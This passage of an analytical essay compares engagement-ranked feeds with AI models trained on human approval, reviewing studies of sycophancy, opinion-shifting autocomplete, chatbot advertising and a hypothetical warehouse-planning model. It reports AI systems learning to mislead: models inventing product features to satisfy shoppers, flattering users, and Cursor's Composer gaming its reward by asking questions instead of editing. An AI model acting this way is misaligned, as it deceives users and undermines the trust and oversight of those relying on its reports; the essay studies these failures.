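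*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) disputes that these results show ordinary training on approval teaches models to mislead. It reports that the training code had cut the stories so short that about 87% of the questions could not be answered from the remaining text, so the language model could not learn to be right. The reward model was not given the story at all, so it could score an argument only on how good it sounded.

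Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the story experiments with full stories and a newer model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training as the reward rose. When they cut the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, although it did not fall as the reward rose. They did not repeat the human evaluations or the programming experiment. They also accept that training on users' ratings can reward misleading answers and has done so in deployed systems. Their objection concerns standard training with paid evaluators.

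The critique greatly weakens the claim about standard training, but the original human results still show that training on approval can make an answer more convincing when neither the writer nor the judge has the information needed to get it right. This applies to some proposals. Raters comparing two business plans can't yet know which forecast will come true, so a reward model trained on their choices may learn which forecast sounds more credible. The repaired experiment is the better guide for questions that raters can check against a document, and in that experiment training on approval made the model more accurate.

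### Correcting the reward

If developers know which trait to look for, they can add a penalty for it to the reward. Shapira and colleagues calculate the smallest correction that keeps training from making sycophancy more common. In the Sydney example, playing along earned 1 more unit of reward, so subtracting 1 from the reward for every answer that plays along would keep the share of such answers at 30%. The rest of the training could continue as before.

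To penalize sycophancy, developers need a reliable way to detect that a user's belief is false and that the answer endorses it, much as YouTube needed a way to identify borderline videos. The penalty also has no effect on other traits, such as a tendency to invent product details.

Broader remedies have had mixed results. Williams and colleagues added ordinary safety training, which improved the models' scores on safety tests but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. They also used a language model to remove problematic conversations from the training data. This worked better, but the trained model sometimes learned subtler forms of manipulation that the filter had missed.

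After withdrawing its update, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also promised to block a release if expert testers had serious concerns about a model's behaviour, even if the trial with users looked good.

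## Whether people notice what has been selected for them

The second premise of the argument from precedent is that people don't notice and allow for the attributes that a ranking or training method favors in the options they are shown. If they did, the selection could do little harm. Researchers have tested this premise for feeds by asking users what they think they are being shown, and for AI models by giving people a slanted assistant and asking afterwards whether they noticed the slant.

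### What people believe about their feeds

*People Think That Social Media Platforms Do (but Should Not) Amplify Divisive Content* (Rathje et al.) reports a survey of 511 Americans who matched the population by age, gender, and race or ethnicity. Participants thought that divisive posts, moral outrage, negativity and misinformation were likely to go viral but shouldn't. They thought accurate, nuanced and educational posts should go viral but probably wouldn't. Most participants shared these views, which varied little with their politics or how much they used social media.

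Someone can hold this belief without knowing whether outrage makes up a tenth or half of what they read. The survey also asked about general kinds of content, and people may answer differently when they see a particular post. In the audit by Milli and colleagues, users who rated individual tweets were largely willing to keep attacks on the other side. They may have considered those attacks accurate rather than divisive.

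In the mid-2010s, many people did not know that Facebook selected what they saw. Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015) interviewed 40 Facebook users in and around Champaign, Illinois, for *I always assumed that I wasn't really that close to [her]*. They asked each user to imagine that a friend had shared a public story and to say whether it would appear in their feed. Twenty-five of the 40 (62.5%) believed that they received everything their friends posted. When they missed something, they blamed themselves for scrolling too fast or visiting too rarely. Participants also often assumed that a friend had chosen to leave them out. With such a small sample, the true share could easily have been anywhere from about half to three quarters.

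Three of the 15 people who knew about the filtering had learned of it from other people or the news. Most had worked it out by noticing that they saw far more from some friends than from others. They could do this because they had a rough idea of how often each friend posted. Nobody has a similar idea of how many angry posts there are to choose from, so people could not notice in the same way that their feed favoured angry posts.

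Eslami and colleagues then showed participants everything their friends had posted next to what Facebook had shown them. People who had not known about the filter were surprised and angry, and participants were most upset about missing posts from close friends and family. But by the end of the session, most were satisfied with Facebook's selection. Two to six months later, most were about as satisfied with their feeds as before, although they used Facebook more actively and felt more in control. People who are unaware of a selection can therefore still approve of much of it once they see it.

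In their audit of X, Epstein and colleagues also asked users which values they thought the ranking amplified. The table compares the average rank correlations based on those answers with the measured correlations.

| Match between users' values and what the ranking amplifies | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| As users perceived it | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| As measured | −0.23 | −0.04 |

Users in both parties overestimated the match by at least 0.2. But Democrats perceived a worse match than Republicans did, and it was in fact worse, so users had some sense of which way the system leaned. The Democrats' perceived figure of about zero is harder to interpret, because people who had no idea what the ranking favoured and guessed would have averaged about the same.

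### Anger in a post and anger in a feed

People overestimate the anger in individual posts rather than overlooking it, according to *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks inflates beliefs about intergroup hostility* (Brady, Luo and colleagues, 2023). The researchers asked people on Twitter how outraged they were around the time they posted, then asked other people to judge the same messages. As Brady summarises the results, observers inferred more intense outrage than the posters reported, and the gap was larger for observers who spent more time on social media learning about politics.

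Authors may understate their own anger, so some of the gap could be their error rather than the readers'. But readers have to infer much of the tone of a written post. Northwestern University's *People online might not be as outraged as you think* (2023) compares posts to text messages, where a father's curt "thanks" can look cold even if he doesn't mean it that way.

In further experiments, overestimating the anger of individuals also led participants to overestimate how outraged the whole network was, how acceptable hostility was there, and how extreme and polarized its members were. A reader who notices anger everywhere may conclude that other people are that angry, when the ranking has selected the angriest things they wrote.

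*Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning* tested the effect of selection separately, in four studies with 7,295 people on a simulated social network. Ranking by engagement filled the feeds with political posts that were moral, emotional and favourable to the reader's own side. Participants then overestimated how commonly people posted such things, and those who overestimated it more tended to say they would post more of them. The studies also tested a "bridging" algorithm, which favours posts that appeal across political divides. It put fewer moral and emotional posts in the feeds, but participants then underestimated how common some of them were.

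In both cases, participants seem to have treated the feed as a fair sample of what people were writing, with little or no allowance for the ranking, whichever direction it was biased in. This is good evidence that people can miss an overall bias in what they are shown, though in these feeds a known objective produced the bias.

People miss what has been selected for them partly through inattention, but also because a difference between feeds is hard to detect in a small sample. Milli and colleagues found that 62% of the political tweets in Twitter's ranked feed were angry, compared with 52% in its chronological feed. Someone who judged every tweet correctly and counted the angry ones among 20 political tweets from each feed would identify the angrier feed only about 74% of the time. With 100 from each, they would be right about 92% of the time. Ordinary users do not count angry tweets, and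 most see only one of the two feeds.

### Recognising a re-ranked feed

*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* re-ranked people's feeds on X by the values they chose and also tested whether they could recognise the result. In the first of its two experiments, 141 people filled in a questionnaire about their values. They then saw two unlabelled feeds side by side, each with 20 posts drawn from about 270 in their own For You feed. One contained posts selected by X's ranking, and the other contained those that most strongly expressed a value the person held, such as caring or tradition. The researchers named the value, defined it, and asked which feed contained more of it.

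Choosing between two feeds, participants were right 76.1% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing. Of the 141 participants, 52 got all four of their trials right, compared with about nine expected from guessing. In the second experiment, 250 people set the values themselves with sliders. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* reports that those who changed one value recognised their feed 72.6% of the time, and those who changed several recognised it 61.5% of the time. Changing more than two values made little further difference.

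These percentages overstate how often people recognised a feed, because a guess is right half the time. If people either recognise a feed or guess, a score of 72.6% means they recognised it in about 45% of trials, and a score of 61.5% means they recognised it in 23%.

The task was also much easier than noticing a tilt in everyday use. Participants knew which values to look for, had a second feed for comparison, and could earn a bonus for four correct answers. The re-ranking was strong, showing fewer than one in ten of the available posts. The results show that people can perceive a strong tilt under favourable conditions, but even then they often miss several tilts combined.

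Some values were easier to recognise than others. Participants picked the right feed in 90% of the trials on caring, but in only 67% of those on novelty. The paper suggests that X's own ranking already favours values such as novelty, so re-ranking for them changes the feed less. If so, people may find it hardest to notice an increase in what already fills their feed. But the difference is uncertain, because only 18 trials concerned novelty.

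Some wrong answers may reflect disagreement about what the posts meant. In *Whose Values?* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), 1,079 people rated the values expressed in 5,211 posts from X and agreed with each other only weakly. For example, everyone who rated a post saying that not all disabilities are visible thought it expressed concern for equality, but they were divided on whether it expressed humility. A language model had labelled the posts in the recognition experiments, so a participant who read them differently from the model could pick the "wrong" feed even after looking carefully at both.

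### How outrage and clickbait are hidden

Readers easily recognise outrage in a single post, and even overestimate it. But they don't notice that the feed as a whole has been selected for it, because they take the ranked feed as a guide to what others are writing. Users can also notice outrage without taking it into account, as when they reply to a post they would rather not have been shown. The survey by Rathje and colleagues is consistent with this last case but doesn't establish it, because it did not record what participants clicked on.

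With clickbait, by contrast, people can often recognise the style of the headline. But, as with YouTube's Wimbledon videos, they can't tell before clicking that the item has little content, although this becomes obvious soon afterwards.

Clickbait is easier to correct than many other hidden attributes because people recognize it soon after they click, so a platform can train its ranking on their reactions.

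Some attributes stay hidden even after people have read the whole item. In Jason Burton's laboratory experiment, for example, the posts that misled readers also seemed insightful to them.

### Writing with a slanted assistant

The best-known experiments on AI suggestions concern assistants that complete people's sentences. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The others had an assistant, based on OpenAI's language model GPT-3, that suggested a continuation whenever they paused. They could accept it word by word, ask for another or ignore it.

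The researchers gave the model hidden instructions to argue that social media is good for society for half of the assisted writers, and that it is bad for the other half. They repeated the instruction just before the writer's latest sentence, because otherwise the model tended to follow a writer who argued strongly for the opposite view. Raters judged that 86% of the complete sentences the model suggested supported the intended side.

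People who wrote alone argued that social media is bad in 38% of their sentences and good in 28%. Those whose assistant favoured one side were about twice as likely to argue for that side. Their opinions shifted too. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those whose assistant had praised social media said it is good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. The shifts were about 0.2 standard deviations in each direction.

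Part of the effect on the writing is explained by paid participants who may have accepted suggestions to finish sooner, as the effect was largest among people who took less than 160 seconds. But the writing of people who took four to six minutes still shifted about half as much as that of the fastest group. Participants also wrote 63% of their sentences entirely by themselves, and only 11.5% came entirely from the model. However, people chose how long to spend, so the slower writers may have differed from the faster ones in other ways, such as how much they cared about the subject.

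The researchers then asked the assisted writers about the assistant. The table groups these writers by whether the model had argued for the view they said they held before writing.

| | Model shared the writer's view | Model opposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreed that the suggestions were "balanced and reasonable" | 10% | 30% |
| Said the assistant had inspired or changed their argument | 34% | about 20% |

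People were least likely to object to the slant when they agreed with it. More than half of those who disagreed with it still called the suggestions balanced and reasonable, and only 15% said the assistant lacked knowledge or expertise.

These answers probably overstate how many people missed the slant. The question combined two things, and someone who noticed that every suggestion praised social media might still have found each one reasonable. Jakesch and colleagues also asked about people's earlier opinions only after the writing task, when the assistant had already influenced some of the answers, which makes the division between the two columns less reliable. The main results don't depend on those reported opinions, because the researchers assigned the assistants at random and the two versions moved people in opposite directions.

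Each sentence the assistant offered was easy to understand, and a writer could see that "it helps create a sense of community" is praise. Most people missed, or did not object to, the fact that nearly all the suggestions favored the same side. Like the tilt in a feed, this slant appeared only when the suggestions were taken together, but chance hid it much less. A model that took each side equally often would produce five suggestions in a row for the same side about 6% of the time. One that took its assigned side 86% of the time would do so about 47% of the time. Many writers therefore had enough evidence to become suspicious, if they had been looking for it.

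### Whether a warning helps

A larger project, *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024), extended the work to political questions and tested a remedy. It comprised two experiments with 2,582 people, and *Science Advances* published the results in March 2026. The issues included standardised testing in education, the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Participants' opinions again moved towards the assistant's side, and most did not realise the assistant was biased.

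Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* reports a shift of roughly half a point on a five-point scale. Jakesch and colleagues reported their effect in standard deviations, so the two are hard to compare.

Some participants received a warning about the bias before they wrote and others afterward, but neither warning made a clear difference. Mor Naaman, who worked on both projects, told Scientific American that "nothing helped".

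This result matters for the second premise because it distinguishes knowing about a slant from allowing for it. A person told that an assistant is biased still has to work out how far their own opinion has moved, and they can't compare it with the opinion they would have formed without help. Similarly, readers of a feed may know that platforms spread outrage without knowing how many of their neighbours are calm.

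The researchers' explanation is that people come to believe what they have written themselves. Consistent with this, Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that suggestions changed opinions more than ready-made arguments did. But Particle.news reports that people's opinions shifted even when they did not accept the suggested text. If that is right, writing the assistant's words can't be the whole explanation. Jakesch and colleagues raise the possibility that suggestions also influence people by interrupting them as they decide what to say next.

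People can be swayed even when they see that an AI disagrees with them. In one task from *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a group of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, saw an AI's answer and could then change their own. They changed it in about 33% of the trials when the AI disagreed, and almost never when it agreed. Working with a biased AI made people's judgements more biased. Participants could see each disagreement, but the bias was a pattern across 300 trials.

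### Recommendations that may be advertisements

People may not think to check an essay assistant for slant, because there is no obvious reason for it to favour one side. Users might be expected to look out for advertising, since it is more familiar. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) tested a chatbot that worked personalised advertisements into its answers, averaging nearly eight product mentions per conversation.

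In the versions with advertising, between 67% and 88% of participants noticed products or brands, but fewer recognised them as advertising. About 35% of participants said they could not detect chatbot advertisements. Another 30% said it depended, for example on whether they had asked for a recommendation or whether the product seemed out of place. One participant felt the chatbot "was just giving suggestions".

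When a chatbot recommends a sponsored product, the hidden attribute is the payment. A recommendation for a brand of running shoe can read the same whether the manufacturer paid for it or the shoe suits the runner best, so reading it more carefully would not reveal the sponsorship. Repeated recommendations of the same brand might reveal it, but most people buy running shoes too rarely to notice the pattern.

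A label could solve this problem more easily than a warning solves the problem of a slanted assistant, since the company knows which mentions it was paid for and can mark each one. It may be impossible to label an attribute that arose in training, because the developers might not know it is there. Labels would not necessarily put people off, since a few participants thought advertisements could be useful in settings such as a grocery store's chatbot.

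The study relied mainly on people's own reports of whether they could detect advertising, which is a weak measure. Some who felt confident may have been wrong, and others may have suspected recommendations that nobody had paid for. A better test would mix paid and unpaid recommendations and count how often people told them apart.

### Slants that researchers planted

Evidence on both feeds and AI suggestions shows that people can understand every item and still miss a pattern in the selection. On X, and in the simulated network that ranked posts by engagement, an objective produced the pattern. In the experiments with writing assistants and chatbot advertising, researchers introduced it deliberately. Those experiments show how people respond to an existing slant, but they can't show that training on human approval would create one, or that people would miss it if it did.

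A slant that arises in training could be harder to notice than a planted one. Jakesch and colleagues deliberately gave their model a strong slant to find out what such a model could do. If a model trained on ratings took one side in 55% of its suggestions, a writer would need to see hundreds of them to be confident that it was slanted. Such a weak slant would presumably also shift opinions less.

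Training could also produce attributes that are easier to spot. Flattery, for example, shows in how a model talks, and people can compare that with a lifetime of conversation. But a model that had always been flattering might attract less attention than ChatGPT did when it suddenly became more so.

The evaluators in the disputed study by Wen and colleagues judged models changed by training rather than by an instruction. But they were looking for errors in single answers, not for bias across a set of options.

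An experiment like the feed-recognition ones could fill the gap. Researchers could train a model on users' ratings and measure which attributes became more common. They could then show people two unlabelled slates that the model wrote for the same request, one before this training and one after. Some participants would be told which attribute to look for, and others would describe any difference they saw. A third group would see only the slate from after training and say whether anything about it seemed one-sided. Suppose the first group could tell the slates apart, but the third group noticed one-sidedness no more often than people shown only the slate from before training. That would mean the attribute was hidden from most people choosing in practice, even though people who knew to look for it could see it.

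## How choosing from a feed differs from choosing among AI proposals

### A disputed comparison

In *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*, Vendrov and Nixon (2019) argued that people worried about advanced AI should work on feeds. They saw feeds as an early case of the general problem of getting AI systems to serve human values, and thought that billions of users would quickly show which remedies failed. They wanted recommenders to aim for what people would want if they had more information and more time to deliberate. They also counted personal assistant software as a recommender, though a less central example, because its users have to say what they are looking for.

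The alignment researcher Rohin Shah rejected most of this. Shah found the popular arguments that feeds do harm unconvincing, partly because many of the supposed problems seem to predate recommenders. In 2021 Vendrov and Nixon added a note to their essay conceding that the evidence of concrete harm was weak, but said their main argument did not depend on it. Shah also held that alignment concerns systems that deliberately plan in new situations, and that recommenders do not do this. A commenter on the essay replied that recommenders trained by reinforcement learning can produce new sequences of actions in pursuit of an objective. Shah thought most such systems were better described as repeating what had worked before.

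The argument from precedent does not depend on whether the AI system plans, because none of the argument's four premises requires that. Training that favours answers people accept can produce a set of proposals full of flattering forecasts, whether or not the model has any goal.

In a comment on the essay, an engineer who worked on Netflix's recommender raised the more practical objection that they did not know how anyone would measure whether a recommender was aligned with its users. The engineer argued that people would surely rather have Netflix's choices than random ones, and that if recommending what people say they want made more of them cancel, it would be unclear what they really wanted. This is a serious problem for measuring alignment as a whole. It matters less for a single attribute, since someone who can't define a good plan can still check whether projects run late more often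 than their plans predicted.

Critics have since applied the comparison to chatbots. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026) reports that the researcher Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI in February 2026 because it introduced ads in ChatGPT, and that she wrote an essay accusing the company of making Facebook's mistakes. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researcher quit over ads because she doesn't trust her former employer*, she argues that Facebook promised strong data protection and then weakened it under pressure from its advertising business. An opinion article in the Miami Herald answers the objection that chatbots are not social networks by saying the issue is the business model, not the technology. But a developer without advertisers could have the same problem, as the well-meaning platform does in Kleinberg and colleagues' model.

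Others think that AI will have the opposite effect from social media. Burn-Murdoch (2026), in *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, used survey data on political opinions to test the most popular chatbots and found that all of them nudged people away from the most extreme positions. Roper (2026), in *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*, reports that the writer Dan Williams calls language models "a technocratising force" that returns influence to experts. Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026) contrasts this with an article on "AI psychosis", in which chatbots appear to feed users' delusions.

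Burn-Murdoch's result is a good reason not to expect AI models to repeat the particular faults of feeds. But a pull towards expert opinion is also an attribute that users might not take into account, even if it is welcome.

### What goes onto the slate

An AI model writes its options instead of selecting from existing posts, so training can give all of them the same property. In the example with a thousand items, a reader who picked the least sensational of the ten on the slate reduced sensationalism from 1.9 to 0.7, because the items differed. If a generator had written ten items that all scored 1.9, the reader's choice would have made no difference. Readers therefore have a harder time avoiding hidden attributes when they choose among AI proposals than when they choose from a feed, at least when training affects every option the same way.

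Someone who dislikes every option an AI model proposes can ask it for a more cautious plan, or for the best argument against each option. Feeds seldom take such requests. Being able to ask makes an attribute less likely to stay hidden, provided the person thinks to ask about it. But requests can also make matters worse. Shah imagined people telling a feed to find examples of how terrible their opponents are, without ever asking for examples of the opposite.

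The attributes that matter in a proposal are also often harder to detect by reading it. Readers can see anger in a post's wording, but the risk in a plan depends on events that have not happened yet. Software is a partial exception, because programmers can run it. GitHub's *The road to better completions* describes testing a code completion model by checking whether the completed code builds and passes its tests. Such tests can find errors but may miss weaknesses in the design.

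### How people choose

*Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) argues that quick, emotional reactions are overrepresented in the behaviour that feeds learn from. A manager who takes time to compare AI-proposed plans is less likely to choose by reflex, and so less likely to accept a visible attribute without weighing it. Taking time helps much less with attributes that even a careful reader can't see.

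Some choices among AI outputs are not deliberate, though. The code editor Cursor has a model called Tab that predicts a programmer's next change, which the programmer can accept with one keystroke. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, 2025) reports that Tab handles over 400 million requests a day. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* gives the example of a therapy chatbot that prolongs conversations by validating a client's feelings, even if this delays progress. The client may think carefully about whether to open the chatbot but then keep talking on impulse.

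Developers can also replace records of behaviour with ratings that people give after reflection. This should weaken attributes that succeed by provoking a reflex, but it offers little protection against a misleading forecast, which raters can't yet check.

The number of choices also matters. Suppose an attribute raises the chance that people accept a proposal from 50% to 52%. Detecting this reliably takes about 20,000 choices, half with the attribute and half without. A system like Tab could collect that many within minutes, while a firm whose managers choose 200 plans a year would need a century. A model trained on only a few choices is therefore less likely to pick up an attribute with such a small effect. This protection disappears if the developer pools reactions from thousands of firms. A manager who makes few choices also has less chance to learn from experience what the model tends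 to leave out.

On X, a user's reactions influence what that user sees next. Many people who use an AI model to write plans have no such influence, so they can't worsen its bias by picking biased plans or correct it by refusing them. Where people's choices do feed back into training, it will tend to reduce attributes that people notice and dislike, and increase those that help a proposal win without being noticed.

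### The missing baseline

An AI model has no equivalent of the chronological feed to serve as a baseline. Its output can be compared with that of an earlier version, another company's model or a person, and the choice can change the conclusion. Tappin's *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* discusses a study that found chatbots 49% more sycophantic than humans. The humans were advice columnists and strangers on Reddit. Someone deciding whether to consult a chatbot or a friend needs a comparison with friends, who may flatter more than strangers do.

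Hidden attributes of AI proposals, taken in the aggregate, are more likely to go unnoticed because there is no obvious baseline to compare the proposals with. A user of X can compare the ranked feed with the chronological one, but a manager choosing among five AI-generated plans can't remove the effect of the training that shaped them.

### Five plans that understate the risk

Suppose a manager asks an AI model for plans to move a warehouse before Christmas. The developer trained the model on how often managers accept its plans. Managers prefer plans with a low stated risk of delay, so training rewarded low estimates whether or not they were accurate.

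In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) showed that training can have this kind of effect. They trained small language models to advise shoppers on three products. The model could see each product's features, but the shopper had to ask about them. Another language model played the shoppers, who chose a product or bought nothing, and said which of two conversations they preferred. As training on these immediate judgements continued, satisfaction rose, but shoppers ended up worse off than if they had bought nothing. The models often exaggerated or invented good features and played down bad ones. For example, one trained model told a shopper who needed an 8K screen that two of the products had one, although neither did.

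In the disputed study by Wen and colleagues, the model often lacked the information needed to answer correctly. Here the model had that information and still learned to misstate it, because the person judging the answer could not check it. The warehouse manager is in a similar position to that person when she reads a forecast.

Suppose moving the warehouse would save her firm $200,000, but missing the deadline would cost $1 million. The move is worthwhile only if the risk of missing the deadline is below 20%. The table gives invented risks for five plans in two cases. In both, the stated risks are too low by an average of 20 percentage points, but in one case the error is the same for every plan and in the other it varies.

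| Plan | Actual risk | Stated risk, same error | Stated risk, varying error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 10% | 20% |
| B | 35% | 15% | 25% |
| C | 40% | 20% | 20% |
| D | 45% | 25% | 10% |
| E | 50% | 30% | 25% |

If the error is the same for every plan, the manager who picks the plan with the lowest stated risk gets plan A, which is the safest of the five. But she expects to gain $100,000 on average, when plan A will lose $100,000 on average. Her mistake is going ahead with any of the five plans, so choosing a different one would not correct it.

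If the error varies, she picks plan D. Its stated risk is also 10%, but its actual risk is 45%, so it loses $250,000 on average, compared with $200,000 for a plan picked at random. Comparing the plans has made her worse off because the plan with the lowest stated risk has the largest error.

She can still correct a good deal by choosing. She can reject a plan that is too expensive, that her staff would hate or that relies on lorries she knows are booked in December. She can also check the stated risks against her firm's records. If seven of its last 20 moves were late, a stated risk of 10% should make her suspicious. If she added 20 points to every figure, she would reject all five plans in both cases, although with varying errors she would still think D was the safest. But she can't work out the size of the error from the five plans, so she needs outside information to make this correction.

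An audit like those of Twitter would compare the model's plans with plans from the same model before it was trained on acceptance. Suppose the average stated risk falls from 35% before this training to 20% after it, while the average actual risk stays at 40%. The audit would find the 15-point drop in stated risk. If stated risks typically vary by 15 points from plan to plan, five plans from each version would be too few to rule out chance, but plans from each version for 50 different requests would be enough.

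The audit would not show whether the training had made the plans safer or the figures less accurate. To find out, the auditors would need independent estimates of the risk or records of outcomes. They would also miss the five points by which the earlier version already understated the risk, much as a chronological feed can include accounts the user found through the ranking.

### Comparing generators and counting attributes

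The precedent suggests several ways to find or reduce such attributes. One is to compare slates from generators with different training. A developer can do this fairly easily if it keeps earlier versions of its model. A customer usually has to use another company's model, which may share the bias because its developer also trained it on approval.

Asking people how satisfied they are with each generator may not reveal the difference. Liang and colleagues had 200 people each shop with one of two models, one trained on immediate judgements and the other on judgements made after a simulated outcome. The table gives the results.

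| | Trained on immediate judgements | Trained on judgements after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

At first, people rated the two models almost equally. Each person used only one model, as most customers do. If they had consulted both, they might have been warier, because conflicting answers about whether a screen is 8K would have given them a reason to check.

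Developers can also measure a named attribute across many proposals. Cursor did this with Composer, a model that edits code. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026) describes turning users' reactions into rewards and releasing a new version as often as every five hours. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and it received no penalty for code it did not write, so it learned to avoid risky edits by asking clarifying questions.

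A programmer who got one of these questions would probably have thought it sensible. The pattern was visible only across many conversations, and Cursor found it because its engineers were tracking how often Composer made edits. They then changed the reward, which stabilised the rate. This hidden attribute arose from training on real users' reactions, rather than from a slant that researchers had planted. Cursor does not say how many users noticed, and some may have complained.

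Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are harder to get away with in real use than in simulated tests, because people trying to get work done are less forgiving. That is true of tricks that obstruct their work, but a model that made its code look more reliable than it was might please them for months.

Counting is limited because someone has to choose what to count. GitHub uses a language model to score code suggestions for quality, relevance and helpfulness, but suggestions biased towards one company's software could score well on all three. Measurement can also serve the opposite purpose. Vendrov and Nixon warned that a system that can reduce anger can also increase it.

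They also suggested sending users a monthly summary of what their recommender had shown them. A similar summary might show the head teacher with the energy bill that 31 of the last 40 ideas she received involved buying equipment. She wouldn't have to spot the pattern herself, but she would need a baseline to know whether 31 was too many. Many people would ignore the summary. The Netflix engineer reported that only a small fraction of users rate what they watch, and that controls often fail because nobody uses them.

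### Judging after the outcome

In Liang and colleagues' alternative training method, simulated shoppers judged the conversation after seeing a language model's prediction of how their purchase turned out, such as whether the screen met their needs. Training on these later judgements raised both satisfaction and the benefit shoppers received. The method works because the assistant's words can make a shopper more optimistic but don't affect the prediction. Even an inaccurate prediction gives the assistant no reason to mislead, as long as the errors don't depend on what the assistant said.

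Predicting whether a screen is 8K is much easier than predicting the outcome of a warehouse move. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their method may need to be more elaborate for decisions with many stages. Their models were also small by current standards, and their shoppers had clear requirements.

A developer could wait for real outcomes instead, but these arrive slowly and depend partly on luck. Plan A has a 70% chance of meeting the deadline, so the manager would probably praise it. To uncover the error, the firm would have to follow many plans. Suppose it carried out 20 plans, each with a stated risk of 10%. It would expect two to be late, but if the actual risk were 30%, about six would be. If the stated risk were correct, six or more would be late only about 1% of the time. A manager who carries out two such plans a year would need ten years to collect this evidence.

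People also see outcomes only for the plans they choose. If the manager rejects a plan because its honest forecast gives a 30% risk, nobody learns that the forecast was right. Likewise, people in Liang and colleagues' study who bought nothing received no further information before giving their second rating.

Shah described other ways training on later judgements could go wrong. A developer might collect too few judgements, so that the reward model gives high scores to harmful answers unlike any in its training data. The developer might also collect them from people whose tastes differ from those of most users. Finally, people looking back may disapprove of harmless fun. This last problem seems less serious for a warehouse move than for a feed, because people can more easily agree on whether a deadline was missed than on whether an evening was wasted.

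### Changing the objective

GitHub originally optimised its code suggestions for acceptance rate, the share of suggestions that programmers accepted. It realised that this could favour many short, simple suggestions, which are easy to accept but save little work, so it began to measure how much of the accepted text stayed in the code, among other things. GitHub reports that its newer model produces 20% more text that programmers accept and keep, and has a 12% higher acceptance rate.

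The change did not end the problem, because an early version trained with the new rewards wrote overly long suggestions with too many comments. GitHub had to penalise unnecessary comments. As with Facebook's points for comments and reactions, engineers had to find out what each new formula encouraged and then adjust it. GitHub's engineers could see the superfluous comments in the code, but an understated risk would be harder to find.

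Cursor's Tab shows how an objective can also make it worthwhile for a model to offer nothing. In a simplified version of its reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25 and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for making a suggestion is

0.75 × p − 0.25 × (1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The model Cursor trained with a more complex version of this reward made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions would have stayed about the same (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), while programmers would have seen many fewer unwanted ones.

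A planning model rewarded only for acceptance has no comparable reason to recommend leaving the warehouse where it is. A developer could add a reward for advising against a move when every plan is too risky. But Tab's formula alone would not be enough, because the model still earns 0.75 when a manager accepts a plan with an understated risk. The reward would have to depend on the actual risk, and the developer would then face the same delays and missing outcomes as before.

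### Drawing options from several sources

The manager could also ask several AI models, or a colleague, for plans. This makes it less likely that one generator's bias affects the whole slate, but it takes more time and money and helps little if the sources share a bias.

Mixing sources can put accurately described plans at a disadvantage. Suppose the model understates every risk by 20 points, but plan A now comes from a colleague who correctly puts its risk at 30%. The model puts the risks of the other four plans at 15%, 20%, 25% and 30%. Plan A is still the safest, but it now appears tied for the riskiest. A manager who takes the figures at face value will pick plan B, which is listed at 15% but has an actual risk of 35%. If all five plans had come from the model, she would have picked plan A and done slightly better.

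She would do better to ask the colleague to estimate the risk of all five plans. The colleague would judge every plan by the same standard, and if the estimates differed greatly from the model's, she would know that something was wrong. If she asked a second AI model instead, she would need one whose training did not reward low estimates, and she might have no way of finding out whether it did.
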